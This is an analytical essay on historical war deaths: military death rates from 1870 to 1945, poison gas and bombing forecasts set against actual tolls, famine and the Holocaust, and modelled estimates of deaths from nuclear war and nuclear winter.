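deaths = population × share mobilized × death rate per soldier-year × years served

A soldier-year is one person in uniform for one year. Germany is a useful case because it fought major wars in 1870–1871, 1914–1918 and 1939–1945. The table uses Hirschfeld and colleagues' figures for 1914–1918 and commonly cited figures for the other two wars, including the historian Rüdiger Overmans's estimates for 1939–1945. The average years served are approximate and based on the size of the army during each war.

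| | 1870–1871 | 1914–1918 | 1939–1945 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 40 million | 67.8 million | 80 million |
| Men mobilized | 1.45 million | 13.2 million | 18.2 million |
| Share mobilized | 3.6% | 19.5% | 22.8% |
| Average years served | 0.5 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Death rate per soldier-year | 6.2% | 7.0% | 11.2% |
| Military deaths | 45,000 | 2.04 million | 5.3 million |

Germany's military deaths rose about 45-fold from the first war to the second. The share of the population mobilized grew 5.4-fold, years served 4.4-fold, and population 1.7-fold, while the death rate rose by only about 13 percent.

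The death rate is the least certain of these numbers because it depends on the estimate of years served. If the average German soldier of 1914–1918 served for three years instead of 2.2, the rate was 5.1 percent, lower than in 1870–1871. The estimated rise is small partly because disease killed a smaller share of soldiers. Disease caused about a quarter of German military deaths in 1870–1871 but less than a tenth in 1914–1918, so the death rate from combat alone rose by roughly 40 percent.

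France lost the war of 1870–1871, and about 139,000 of its soldiers died. Even if 2 million men served for half a year each, which is a generous assumption, the death rate was about 14 percent a year. From 1914 to 1918, France mobilized 8.1 million men, about a fifth of its population, and 1.33 million of them died. If they served two and a half years on average, the death rate was about 6.6 percent a year. The rate therefore fell by at least half between the two wars, and the much higher toll came from larger armies and longer service.

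Rates also varied widely within a single war. Prost reports that the French army lost 310,000 men in the first four months of the First World War. The army had about 4 million men in uniform, so this was an annual rate of about 23 percent, more than three times the average for the whole war.

Germany's military deaths rose 2.6-fold from the First World War to the Second, and the largest contributor was a 60 percent rise in the death rate. Better weapons may have been partly responsible, but about half of Germany's military deaths in the Second World War came in the last ten months or so, when its armies were collapsing and Hitler refused to surrender. The total also includes several hundred thousand men who died in captivity.

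### Why armies grew

Several governments could already conscript most young men by 1914. Germany and France each mobilized about 81 percent of the men fit for duty. Britain started with a small professional army but had 5.3 million soldiers by November 1918, according to the Western Front Association's *Statistics of the Military Effort of the British Empire* (2026). Britain had no conscription until 1916, and the enthusiasm of its many early volunteers is some of the best evidence for the role of nationalism. Governments also needed money, and Britain's national debt grew more than tenfold during the war.

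Armies of millions also had to be fed. Before railways, an army lived largely off the land it marched through, and a very large one would soon have starved. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) argue in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* that this limit explains why mass armies came so late. They collected data on army sizes and mobilization rates for 13 great powers from 1600 to 2000 and tested for shifts at three dates: 1789, the year of the French Revolution; 1859, when France became the first country to make major military use of railways; and 1970, around the time cruise missiles began to make large armies less useful.

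Onorato and colleagues found that mobilization rose after 1859 and fell after 1970, but they found no significant rise after 1789. If the tail of war sizes did become heavier at 1789, a general rise in mobilization is unlikely to be the reason. When they added the length of each country's railway network to their analysis, countries with more track mobilized more people, and the 1859 date no longer had a significant separate effect.

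One objection is that states planning for large wars may have built more railways, so the plans would explain both the track and the armies. Onorato and colleagues reply that governments expecting war often took over railways or influenced their routes but, with a few exceptions, did not build more track. Another problem is that railways spread along with steelworks, schools and modern tax systems. The study controls for income, political regime and literacy (its stand-in for nationalism), but these measures are crude. Literacy had no clear effect on its own, but railways had a larger effect where more people could read. This fits the idea that nationalism made people willing to fight but mattered much more once trains could carry and supply them.

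### The case for artillery

Rifles caused about nine in ten German combat casualties in 1870–1871. In 1914–1918, explosive weapons caused about half of them or more. New guns contributed to this change, as did factories that now produced shells by the million. British artillery fired about 1.5 million shells in the week before the infantry attacked on the Somme in 1916.

Germany's death rate did not fall, although dispersion, cover, better medicine and the growing share of soldiers with jobs behind the lines should have lowered it by 1918. This suggests that weapons had become considerably more dangerous. Artillery also helped to lengthen the war, so weapons caused some of the growth in years served.

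Comparing countries makes weapons look less important. Romania and Serbia fought mostly on fronts with far less artillery than France and Germany faced, yet they lost about a third of the men they mobilized, roughly twice the French and German share. Prost attributes these high losses partly to disorganization and shortages of food and medical care, though he warns that the records are poor.

### Why the contributions don't add up

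The four factors multiply, so the deaths can't be split into a share caused by mobilization and a share caused by weapons. If Germany had mobilized only 3.6 percent of its people in 1914–1918 and the other factors had stayed the same, about 380,000 German soldiers would have died, or 1.66 million fewer. If it had mobilized as many people as it did but they had served for only half a year on average, about 460,000 would have died, or 1.57 million fewer. These two reductions add up to 3.2 million, more than the 2.04 million German soldiers who died.

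On a logarithmic scale, where the factors add instead of multiply, mobilization accounts for 44 percent of the growth in German deaths between 1870–1871 and 1914–1918, years served for 39 percent, population for 14 percent and the death rate for 3 percent. These shares are a poor guide to causes because the factors influenced one another. The same industries supplied the rails that carried soldiers to the front and the shells that killed them there. Without mass armies, there would have been no continuous front for artillery to bombard, and heavy losses led governments to call up more men.

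Artillery's deadliness depended on mass armies, which put more men within reach of each shell. Prost notes that the French had about one man per meter of front and the Germans about one per two meters, and suggests this as one reason for the higher Allied losses. At those densities, a shell landing on the French line would hit twice as many men on average as one landing on the German line. A smaller French army would therefore have lost fewer men, both because fewer soldiers would have been at risk and because each German shell would have hit fewer of them.

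### Civilians and prisoners

Many civilian deaths in the Second World War did not depend on advanced weapons. Famine and the murder of Europe's Jews together killed about 25 million people, allowing for some overlap, or roughly 35 to 40 percent of all deaths in the war. The bombing of German and Japanese cities, including the two atomic bombs, killed at least 1 million, or about 1.5 percent.

The largest famine was in the occupied Soviet Union. In 1941, Nazi officials drew up the Hunger Plan, which envisaged expelling and starving 30 million people so that Germany could take their grain. Germany never carried out the plan in full, but Ó Gráda estimates in a VoxEU column that German requisitioning killed about 4 million people. About 7 million Soviet citizens, including prisoners of war, starved in occupied areas. At least another million died of hunger elsewhere in the country, mostly in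 Leningrad during the German blockade.

Prisoner deaths are some of the clearest evidence that policy mattered more than weapons. In the Second World War, more than half of the 5.7 million Soviet soldiers whom Germany captured died in captivity, compared with a few percent of its British and American prisoners. In the First World War, Germany and its allies held more than 2 million Russian prisoners, of whom about 180,000 died.

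The Nazis and their collaborators murdered about half of Europe's 11.4 million Jews. They shot around 2 million, many at close range beside mass graves, and let hundreds of thousands die in ghettos. In the extermination camps, they used engine exhaust and a pesticide. Railways and a modern bureaucracy made the murders faster and more systematic, but the technology was not new to war. In Ó Gráda's view, the war itself made the Holocaust possible.

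Policy also affected food supplies in other countries. Germany kept consumption at about 3,000 calories per person a day throughout the war, partly by taking food from the people it occupied. Japan's consumption fell to 1,680 calories by the end, but rationing prevented mass starvation at home during the war. In Greece, German occupation and an Allied blockade led to a famine that killed about 300,000 people, or 5 percent of the population. The western Netherlands had enough food until late 1944, when the occupiers blocked deliveries in response to a rail strike. The resulting shortage killed between 15,000 and 25,000 people.

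Gerlach argues that historians pay too little attention to Allied violence, which by his count killed at least 10 million noncombatants. His essay is openly polemical, but the Bengal famine supports part of his case. It killed about 2.1 million people according to Ó Gráda, or 3 million according to the World Peace Foundation. British officials had destroyed boats and crops to slow a Japanese invasion, a cyclone added to the damage, and the government failed to provide enough relief.

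The economist Amartya Sen famously argued that Bengal had enough food during its famine but the poor could not afford it. Ó Gráda disagrees, because government searches in late 1943 found almost no hoarded stocks. He believes that food was short and that Bengal is better understood as a war famine. In either case, the deaths differ from those under the Hunger Plan, whose planners intended people to starve. Natural causes also make it hard to say how many famine deaths were due to policy. Drought contributed to the famine in Henan, China, which killed about 2 million people, and poor harvests contributed to the one in Vietnam, which killed about 1 million.

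Modern weapons still contributed indirectly to many of these deaths. Germany needed tanks, aircraft and artillery to conquer territory with tens of millions of people so quickly. Japan needed a modern navy to seize Java, where 1.3 to 2.4 million people died in a famine under its occupation. But once an army controlled a region's food, it could starve the population with little more than guards and rifles.

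## Forecast and actual deaths from poison gas and bombing

In the 1930s, many Europeans expected the next war to begin with air raids that would kill hundreds of thousands of people in cities, some of them with gas. When the war came, armies hardly used gas in battle, and air attacks killed about a tenth as many people in Britain as officials had feared. But by 1945, bombing had killed hundreds of thousands of people in Germany and Japan.

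### Poison gas in the First World War

The first gas weapons failed. French troops used tear-gas grenades in 1914, in amounts so small that the Germans did not notice. In January 1915, the Germans fired 18,000 tear-gas shells at the Russians, but according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Poison Gas in World War I* (2013), most of the gas froze instead of vaporizing.

The first successful gas attack came near Ypres, in Belgium, on April 22, 1915. German soldiers opened thousands of cylinders and let the wind carry about 160 tons of chlorine over the French trenches. *Chemical Warfare and Medical Response During World War I* (Fitzgerald, 2008) puts the dead at more than 1,000. *Understanding chemical warfare in the First World War* (Jones, 2015) suggests 800 to 1,400 and attributes a figure of 5,000 to Allied propaganda.

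Chemists on both sides then looked for stronger agents. *Gas Warfare* (Faith, 2016) dates the first German phosgene attack on the British to December 1915 and the arrival of mustard gas to July 1917. The doses and durations below come from Fitzgerald.

| Agent | First major use | Lethal concentration over 10 minutes (mg per liter) | Persistence outdoors in summer | Protection needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
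| Chlorine | April 1915 | 5.60 | 5 minutes | Mask |
| Phosgene | December 1915 | 0.50 | 10 minutes | Mask |
| Mustard gas | July 1917 | 0.15 | 24 hours | Mask and protective clothing |

By this measure, mustard gas was 37 times as poisonous as chlorine. It caused more than 80 percent of Britain's roughly 186,000 gas casualties, but only about 2.6 percent of its victims died. Most soldiers had good masks by 1917, so the gas mainly burned their skin and eyes.

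Fitzgerald estimates that poison gas caused more than 1.3 million casualties and about 90,000 deaths in the First World War. Those deaths equal roughly 1 percent of the 9.2 to 10.1 million military deaths in the estimates that Prost compared.

Even the figure of 90,000 is doubtful, because well over half of it consists of reported Russian deaths, for which little evidence exists beyond summary statistics. Spartacus Educational's *Poison Gases in the First World War* gives the usual numbers, 56,000 Russian deaths out of 91,198. Faith's table of countries with dependable data covers only France, Germany, Britain and the United States. Russian troops did have poor protection, however, and Roads to the Great War's *Who Suffered the Most from Gas Warfare?* (2018) reports that chlorine killed more than 6,000 of them in attacks on May 31, 1915.

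Russia's overall losses are also poorly known. 1914-1918-Online's *War Losses (Russian Empire)* cites estimates of military deaths from about 511,000 to 908,000, and regards even the highest as far too low. Records this uncertain are unlikely to give a reliable number for gas deaths. If Russian gas deaths were half the usual figure, gas would have killed about 63,000 soldiers in total, or 0.6 to 0.7 percent of the war's military dead.

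Gas injured many more soldiers than it killed. *Poison Gas One of Most Humane Weapons of War*, a newspaper report from the time, summarizes the US Army surgeon general's analysis of American losses. Gas caused 27 percent of American battle casualties, but only 1.87 percent of those gassed died, compared with 23.1 percent of those hit by shells or bullets. StrategyPage's *Short Rounds* gives fatality rates of 3.4 percent for gas and about 16 percent for conventional weapons across the four main armies on the Western Front.

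These comparisons probably make gas look somewhat safer than it was. Doctors struggled to tell gas injuries from panic, so some men counted as surviving casualties may never have inhaled gas. The British total also leaves out men who died of their injuries after the war.

### Masks and weather

Masks improved quickly after Ypres. British soldiers first tied pads over their mouths and noses. They wore chemically treated hoods from July 1915 and, from 1916, a respirator that filtered out most of the gases in use.

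In *ARP* (1938), a guide to air-raid precautions, the British biologist J. B. S. Haldane wrote that a single breath of air containing one part in a thousand of phosgene would probably kill an unprotected person, but someone in a good mask would be safe. The mask would fail only at extreme concentrations, such as those in a room where a large phosgene bomb had just burst.

Weather also limited the effect of gas. The wind carried gas released from cylinders, and at Loos in September 1915 it blew some British chlorine back over British troops. Shells and mortars later made attackers less dependent on the wind, but gas still thinned as it spread. J. E. Mills of the US Chemical Warfare Service calculated that a ton of mustard gas could in theory kill 45 million men. A ton used at the front had caused about 29 casualties, one of them fatal. Dupuy's lethality index has a similar flaw, because it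 also assumes that victims stand where the weapon can reach them.

In *Callinicus* (1925), Haldane defended gas as more humane than shells and bullets, noting that mustard gas killed only about one in 40 of its British casualties. His comparison was fair for soldiers with masks, but it is little help in judging the danger to civilians without them. It also leaves out deaths that gas caused indirectly. German commanders first saw chlorine as a way to drive soldiers out of their trenches so that other weapons could hit them, and anyone who died that way counted as a victim of shells or bullets.

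### Why armies hardly used gas in the Second World War

Between the wars, the public closely linked gas with air raids. Five of the first eight government handbooks on air-raid precautions dealt with gas, according to Titmuss (1950) in *The Expected Attack*, a chapter of the British official history of the Second World War. In 1938, officials assumed that gas might make up a quarter of the bomb load. Britain had made 19.5 million mask filters by the end of 1937, but a reviewer in *The Spectator* (1937) repeated the claim that the masks were about as useful against the worst gases as "so many bowler hats".

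The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas in war, but the ban does not fully explain the restraint that followed. Italy had joined the protocol and still sprayed and bombed Ethiopians with gas in the 1930s. Spain used gas in Morocco, and Japan used it in China. None of their opponents could retaliate on a similar scale, whereas Britain and Germany could have gassed each other's cities. This pattern fits fear of retaliation better than respect for the law.

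Fear may also explain why Germany never used tabun, a nerve agent it stockpiled in thousands of tons. The Allies had nothing comparable, but German leaders suspected that they did. Practical problems also discouraged the use of gas. Enemy troops had masks, and an army that contaminated the ground would have had trouble advancing across it.

Outside battle, Nazi Germany killed more than 2 million people, most of them Jews, in the gas chambers of its death camps. That is over 20 times the usual figure for all gas deaths in the First World War. The guards locked their victims in sealed rooms without masks, so the victims had none of the protections soldiers had. The pesticide used at Auschwitz released hydrogen cyanide, which the French army had fired in shells in 1916 with little effect because it dispersed too fast.

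### How Britain arrived at 600,000 dead

British forecasts of bombing deaths were based on a few raids in the First World War. German aircraft dropped about 300 tons of bombs on Britain, killing 1,413 people and injuring about 3,400, or 16 casualties per ton. In London, the rate was 52 per ton in 16 night raids and 121 in two day raids. In 1924, the Air Staff, the senior officers of the Royal Air Force, adopted a figure of 50 casualties per ton for densely populated areas and assumed that a third of the casualties would die.

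The night-raid figure rested on only 1,088 casualties and an estimated 21 tons of bombs. Titmuss's *The Expected Consequences* lists the figure's faults in a footnote. The official air history gave the tonnage as about 24.5. British anti-aircraft shells had caused 130 of the casualties, and a rush to a shelter had caused 28 more. These corrections lower the rate to 38 casualties per ton. One bomb disaster at a printing works caused another 123 casualties, and excluding those as well lowers the rate to 33.

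Planners kept assuming 50 casualties per ton of bombs while their estimates of German strength grew. The worst raid of the First World War had dropped three tons on London. By 1922 officials feared 75 tons a day, by 1934 150, and by 1937 the Air Staff expected 644 tons a day on Britain. That year, the Committee of Imperial Defence, which coordinated British war planning, considered how to compensate civilians for air-raid injuries. It assumed that 60 days of attacks would kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million. At the assumed casualty rate, this would take 36,000 tons of bombs, or 600 a day, close to the Air Staff's estimate.

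Evidence from the Spanish Civil War at first seemed to support even higher figures. Reports from Barcelona in March 1938 described 3,000 casualties from 42 tons of bombs, so the department in charge of air-raid precautions adopted a rate of 72 casualties per ton. About six months after first using these figures, the Home Office received data for almost the whole war, which showed only 17.2 per ton. Titmuss could not tell from the files whether all the officials who needed the new figure ever saw it.

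### What bombing did to Britain

The actual death toll for the whole war was 60,595, according to *Civilian Casualties caused in the United Kingdom by Bombing*, an appendix to another volume of the official history. Flying bombs and rockets caused about 8,900 of these deaths, and ordinary bombing caused about 51,500 in more than five years. *The Blitz* gives a figure of 41,480 deaths for the main German campaign, from September 1940 to May 1941.

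Titmuss's *Arithmetic of Stress* gives a rate of 15 to 20 casualties per ton of high explosive, including four or five deaths, for night raids on large British cities. The later data from Barcelona had therefore been almost exactly right, and the official multiplier was about three times too high.

Two statistical appendices, *Weight of Bombs dropped on the United Kingdom during 1939–45* and *Civilian Casualties in Gt. Britain caused by enemy action during 1939–45*, provide the data for broader casualty rates for 1940 and 1941, which include the Blitz. The London region had about 93,100 casualties from 8,200 tons of bombs, or 11 per ton. The United Kingdom as a whole had about 187,000 from 57,000 tons, or 3.3 per ton.

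The tonnages are rough estimates, based largely on the number of German flights. For seven heavy raids, the German air force claimed to have dropped 2.7 times as much as the British estimated. If the British underestimated the tonnage by that much for the whole campaign, the real casualty rates per ton were even lower.

Population density explains much of the difference between these rates. In London in early 1941, a ton of bombs caused about 20 casualties in areas with more than 40 people per acre, but only 2.9 in areas with fewer than five. Evacuation and shelters also reduced casualties. So did the German switch to night raids, since day raids caused about 50 percent more casualties per ton, though the planners had already based their multiplier on night raids.

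### Hamburg, Dresden and Tokyo

Deaths from Allied bombing came much closer to the scale that British planners had feared. *The RAF Bombing Campaign in Germany* (Rahder, 1988) gives a range of 300,000 to 600,000 German civilians killed. Richard Overy puts the number for Europe as a whole at around 600,000. The US Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that air attacks killed about 330,000 people in Japan, over 200,000 of them in conventional raids. Some later estimates for Japan are higher, and the total of at least 1 million for Germany and Japan together depends on them.

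In late July and early August 1943, British and American bombers dropped more than 8,000 tons of bombs on Hamburg and killed about 37,000 people, by the usual estimate. Many died in a firestorm, in which separate fires merged and drew in gale-force winds. In Dresden, in February 1945, about 3,900 tons of bombs killed up to 25,000 people, according to a commission of historians that reported in 2010.

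The deadliest conventional raid hit Tokyo on the night of March 9–10, 1945. American bombers dropped about 1,665 tons of incendiaries on crowded districts of wooden houses. The official count was about 84,000 dead and 41,000 injured, but many historians put the deaths at 100,000 or more.

| Attacks | Deaths per ton | Deaths and injuries per ton |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, First World War | 5 | 16 |
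| London night raids, 1917–1918 | 13 | 52 |
| British planning assumption, 1924 | 17 | 50 |
| United Kingdom, 1940–1941 | 0.8 | 3.3 |
| Large British cities at night, 1940–1941 | 4–5 | 15–20 |
| Hamburg, 1943 | About 4 | No reliable figure |
| Dresden, 1945 | About 6 | No reliable figure |
| Tokyo, March 9–10, 1945 | About 50 | About 75 |

The bombing of Hamburg killed no more people per ton of bombs than the raids on large British cities. Its death toll was much higher mainly because the Allies dropped as many tons on Hamburg in ten days as fell on London in two years. In Tokyo, however, deaths per ton exceeded even the Barcelona figure that British officials had adopted in 1938.

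Deaths from large fires could not have been predicted from a fixed number of deaths per ton of bombs, because most of the energy in such a fire comes from the burning city rather than the bombs. A ton of incendiaries might start a few fires that residents could put out, or it might help start a fire too large to put out. The British planning figures covered only high explosive, though Winston Churchill had told Parliament in 1934 that incendiary bombs were the most dangerous form of air attack.

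Even incendiaries varied in how many people they killed. Two American raids on Tokyo in late May 1945 each dropped about twice the tonnage of the March raid, but together they killed only several thousand people. Many residents had left by then, and earlier fires had cleared large areas.

### Rate, timing, morale and ceiling

The British forecast contained several errors. First, it overestimated the number of deaths per ton. At the planners' rate, the 57,000 tons dropped in 1940 and 1941 would have killed about 950,000 people, roughly 21 times as many as actually died. In large cities, the rate was only about four times too high. The rest of the gap arose because the rate was meant for crowded areas, but bombs also fell on suburbs, small towns and fields.

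The planners also got the timing wrong. They expected the main attack at the start of the war, but it came a year later, in September 1940. In 1939, the Air Ministry thought London might receive almost 10,000 tons of bombs in the first fortnight. German aircraft dropped slightly less than that on London in the entire war. The country was hit by more than the 36,000 tons implied by the 1937 projection in 1940 and 1941, but over two years instead of 60 days, which gave people time to leave, build shelters and repair damage.

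Forecasts about morale were the least accurate and had the least evidence. A committee of psychiatrists suggested in 1938 that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one, which would have meant 3 to 4 million cases in six months. The London police asked for 17,000 soldiers to help prevent panic. But a psychiatrist in Barcelona told the Ministry of Health in May 1939 that he had seen no marked increase in severe mental illness under bombing. According to a review of Titmuss's history in The Spectator (1950), psychiatrists' consulting rooms were deserted when the raids came.

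Officials underestimated homelessness. Each ton of high explosive dropped on a large city forced about 80 people out of their homes temporarily and another 35 permanently. Before the war, the government had sent out a million burial forms but made little provision for people who would lose their homes.

None of these errors shows that the planners overestimated the most that bombing could do. Their projection of 600,000 deaths in 60 days works out at 10,000 a day, and the March raid on Tokyo killed more than eight times that in one night. The bombers of 1940 could not have done this, but larger fleets and incendiaries made it possible less than five years later. In mid-1941, British experience would have been poor evidence of what bombing could eventually do, though it would have been good evidence about the German air force of the time.

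The maximum number of people gas could have killed is harder to judge, because no country made a sustained gas attack on a large city in either world war. The low death rate among soldiers with masks does not show how many unprotected civilians such an attack would have killed.

### How much two cases can show

Gas and bombing are well-known examples of failed forecasts partly because people feared them so much. Weapons that proved worse than expected get less attention. Before 1914, many French officers underestimated machine guns and quick-firing artillery, which killed far more soldiers than gas did. A fair test of whether people tend to overestimate how deadly new weapons will be would need a list of predictions chosen without knowing how they turned out. If half of all such predictions were too high, two chosen at random would both be too high a quarter of the time. The forecasts for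 gas and bombing were also closely connected, since many people in the 1930s feared gas mainly because they expected bombers to drop it.

Forecasts can also change the outcome they predict. Fear of bombing led Britain to plan evacuations and shelters. Central London boroughs had about three times the casualty rate of those a few miles farther out, so moving people even a short distance saved lives. Fear of gas led governments to issue masks and keep stocks for retaliation, which made a gas attack less attractive. The precautions that the forecasts encouraged therefore explain part of the gap between forecast and actual deaths, but the British casualty figures alone are not enough to determine how much.

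## Estimates of deaths in a nuclear war

Researchers who estimate deaths in a nuclear war have even less evidence than the British planners of the 1930s had about bombing. Only two nuclear weapons have exploded over cities, and Japan had none to retaliate with. Estimates for larger attacks start from those two cases and add calculations about blast, fire and fallout. Since the 1980s, many have also included the effects of smoke, cold and hunger. The estimates range from a few hundred thousand deaths from one bomb to more than 5 billion from a war between the United States and Russia.

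### Hiroshima and Nagasaki

The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima on August 6, 1945, had the explosive power of about 15 kilotons (15,000 tons) of TNT. The one that hit Nagasaki three days later had about 21 kilotons. American investigators in the 1940s estimated that about 70,000 people died in Hiroshima and 40,000 in Nagasaki. In the 1970s, a group led by Japanese scientists estimated about 140,000 and 70,000 deaths by the end of 1945, give or take 10,000 for each city. The estimates differ mainly because nobody knows how many people were in the cities. Fire destroyed many records, and soldiers, commuters and conscripted Korean workers are hard to count. A fair range for the two cities together is 110,000 to 210,000.

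The US Strategic Bombing Survey attributed 15 to 20 percent of the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki to radiation. Burns and blast injuries killed most of the others. Later cancers added comparatively few deaths. Among about 87,000 survivors in the main follow-up study, radiation had caused roughly 600 cancer deaths by the early 2000s.

The Nagasaki bomb was about 40 percent more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb but killed about half as many people. It exploded well away from the city center, hills shielded some districts, and no firestorm formed. In Hiroshima, a firestorm burned around 13 square kilometers.

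The Hiroshima bomb killed 5 to 9 people per ton of TNT equivalent. This is close to the rate per ton of bombs in Dresden and far below the rate of about 50 in the March raid on Tokyo, which took nearly 300 bombers. The comparison is rough because TNT equivalent and the weight of incendiaries are different measures, but it suggests that the main change was in how much destruction one aircraft could deliver.

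### From one bomb to a war

A one-megaton weapon has 67 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Multiplying Hiroshima's deaths by 67 gives 5 to 9 million for an equally crowded city, but this overstates the effect of blast, because a shock wave spreads through a volume:

area destroyed by blast ∝ yield^(2/3)

By this rule, the area grows only 16-fold, and the toll is 1.1 to 2.3 million. Heat weakens more slowly with distance than blast does, and in clear air the area in which it can start fires grows almost in proportion to yield. The estimate can therefore change about fourfold depending on whether fire or blast causes most of the deaths. The political scientist Lynn Eden showed in *Whole World on Fire* (2004) that American war planners left fire out of their damage calculations for decades because they thought it too hard to predict.

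Population density also affects the number of deaths. The Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, published *The Effects of Nuclear War* in 1979. It estimated that a one-megaton bomb would kill about 220,000 people in Detroit if it exploded on the ground and 470,000 if it exploded in the air. The same air burst would kill about 890,000 people in Leningrad, which was more densely populated.

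The agency estimated that a larger Soviet attack, on American missile silos and bases, would kill between 1 million and 20 million people. The range is wide because ground-level explosions throw up large amounts of radioactive dust, and deaths from this fallout depend on the wind and on how many people find shelter. In an all-out war, the agency estimated that 70 to 160 million Americans and 50 to 100 million Soviet citizens would die. These estimates cover roughly the first month, and the agency warned that the effects it could not calculate were at least as important as those it could.

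In later simulations too, the number of deaths depends heavily on the targets. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, estimated in 2001 that about 1,300 American warheads aimed at Russia's nuclear forces would kill 8 to 12 million people. According to a 2022 estimate, 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs exploding over Indian and Pakistani cities would kill 27 million. In *Plan A*, a 2019 Princeton University simulation, a war between NATO and Russia escalates from single strikes to attacks on cities and kills 34 million people within hours, before fallout takes effect.

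### Soot, cooling and famine

The 1979 study included no estimate of how smoke would affect the climate. Paul Crutzen and John Birks raised the problem in 1982, and a year later a group that included Brian Toon and Carl Sagan calculated that smoke from burning cities could cause a "nuclear winter". So for more than three decades after Hiroshima, official estimates left out the climate effects of smoke, which now account for most of the deaths in the highest estimates.

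The argument is that nuclear explosions would start large fires in cities, and some of the soot would rise into the stratosphere, where rain could not wash it out. Sunlight would heat the soot, making it rise higher, and winds would spread it around the world. The soot would then block sunlight for years, cooling the surface and reducing rainfall. Harvests would fail, including in countries that took no part in the war.

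The best-known estimate of the resulting famine is a 2022 paper in *Nature Food* by Lili Xia, Alan Robock, Toon and other colleagues. They used a climate model to simulate the effects of six amounts of soot, measured in teragrams (Tg), or millions of metric tons. They then used its output to run models of crops and fisheries, and calculated how much food each country would have in the second year after the war.

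| Weapons exploding over cities | Soot (Tg) | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 250 of 15 kilotons | 16 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 250 of 50 kilotons | 27 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 250 of 100 kilotons | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

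The first five scenarios are wars between India and Pakistan. The last includes attacks on the United States, Russia, China, Japan and several European countries. In that scenario, farmland cools by up to 14.8°C and crop calories fall by about 90 percent in the third and fourth years. With 5 Tg of soot, farmland cools by at most 1.5°C and crop calories fall by 7 percent on average over the first five years.

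Direct deaths rise more slowly than the number of weapons, because attackers hit the most crowded places first. Doubling the number of 100-kiloton weapons from 250 to 500 raises direct deaths by only 29 percent. Famine deaths depend much less on how many people live near the targets, and in most of the scenarios they are about 15 times the direct deaths.

The last column counts the people who would get no food if each country gave 1,911 calories a day to as many people as it could. The estimates assume that all international food trade stops, that people eat half of the grain now fed to livestock, and that farmers do not switch to hardier crops. Xia and colleagues calculate that if trade stopped but harvests and the use of feed stayed normal, there would be enough food for only 94.8 percent of the population, leaving about 350 million people without food even without a war. That is more than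 the 255 million in the smallest war, so the 5 Tg result is weak evidence about the danger of soot.

Sharing food could greatly reduce deaths in the middle scenarios. If people ate all the crops now fed to livestock, wasted nothing at home and divided food equally across the world, there would in principle be enough for everyone even with 47 Tg of soot, which could otherwise starve 2.5 billion people. With 150 Tg, available calories would fall by about three-quarters, and these measures could not make up the shortfall.

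*Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system* cites other models in which continued trade and rapid adaptation prevent many, and possibly all, of the famine deaths. That seems optimistic for a world in which several major economies have just lost their largest cities. The review also notes that attacked countries would produce far less fertilizer and pesticide, further reducing harvests. Xia and colleagues leave this out, along with fuel shortages and increased ultraviolet radiation, so not all of their assumptions raise the estimated death toll.

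The assumed weapons are a more serious problem for the headline figure of over 2 billion deaths from a war between India and Pakistan. That figure is for a war with at least 250 weapons of 100 kilotons, all exploding over cities. The two countries probably have around 350 warheads in total, and most outside experts think that neither has tested a weapon that powerful. With 250 weapons of 15 kilotons, the estimate falls to 926 million. The largest scenario uses 4,400 weapons, more than the roughly 3,500 that the United States and Russia keep deployed.

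### How much soot would reach the stratosphere

All these famine estimates take the amount of soot as given. It is the product of several uncertain numbers:

soot = area burned × fuel per square meter × share of fuel that becomes soot × share that escapes rain × share that rises high enough

If 100 bombs each started a fire as large as Hiroshima's, the fires would cover 1,300 square kilometers. The soot would total 5 Tg if each square meter held 240 kilograms of fuel, 2 percent of the fuel became soot, 80 percent of the soot escaped rain, and all of that soot rose high enough. A low-rise suburb might have a tenth as much fuel per square meter, which alone would reduce the soot to 0.5 Tg, even if the fire still burned hot enough to lift all of it.

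Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory disputed the 5 Tg figure in 2018. They simulated the explosion, fire and rising smoke from one 15-kiloton weapon over part of Atlanta and scaled the result up to 100 weapons. They found that only about 0.2 Tg would reach the stratosphere, too little for a nuclear winter. Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen replied that the chosen district had far less to burn than a crowded South Asian city, that wind kept a firestorm from forming, and that the simulation stopped after 40 minutes, while a real city could burn for hours. Reisner's team then ran simulations with more fuel and still found that most of the smoke stayed low.

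The two results differ by a factor of 25. The formula multiplies five factors, so a 1.9-fold difference in each, all in the same direction, would produce that gap. Moderate disagreements about fuel, fire and rain are therefore enough to change whether a regional war is predicted to cause a global famine. A third group, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, found in 2020 that fuel density was critical. Smoke from sparse fuel stayed low enough for weather to remove it, while much of the smoke from dense fuel reached the upper atmosphere.

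Evidence from real fires is inconclusive. Smoke from forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–2020 rose into the stratosphere as sunlight heated it, which supports one step of the argument. But those fires put only 0.006 to 0.02 Tg of soot there, at most 1/250 of the amount in the table's smallest scenario. Robock and Brian Zambri looked for cooling after the American fire raids on Japan in 1945 and found no clear signal, though natural variation could have hidden a small one. In 1991, Sagan warned that burning oil wells in Kuwait might disrupt the climate well beyond the region, but their smoke stayed too low. His mistake is only weak evidence against nuclear winter, because oil wells burn very differently from a city.

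Reisner's result applies to a regional war fought with small weapons. It doesn't show that thousands of larger weapons would be harmless to the climate, since even if each fire produced much less soot, the total could reach several teragrams.

### The National Academies report and the UN panel

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), an independent review requested by Congress, does not estimate a death toll. The committee did no modeling, did not connect its war scenarios to outcomes, and had no mandate to assess fallout. It proposed that future studies start from four cases: a single explosion, a regional war with 150 warheads, and two wars between major powers, one with 400 warheads and one with 2,000 warheads.

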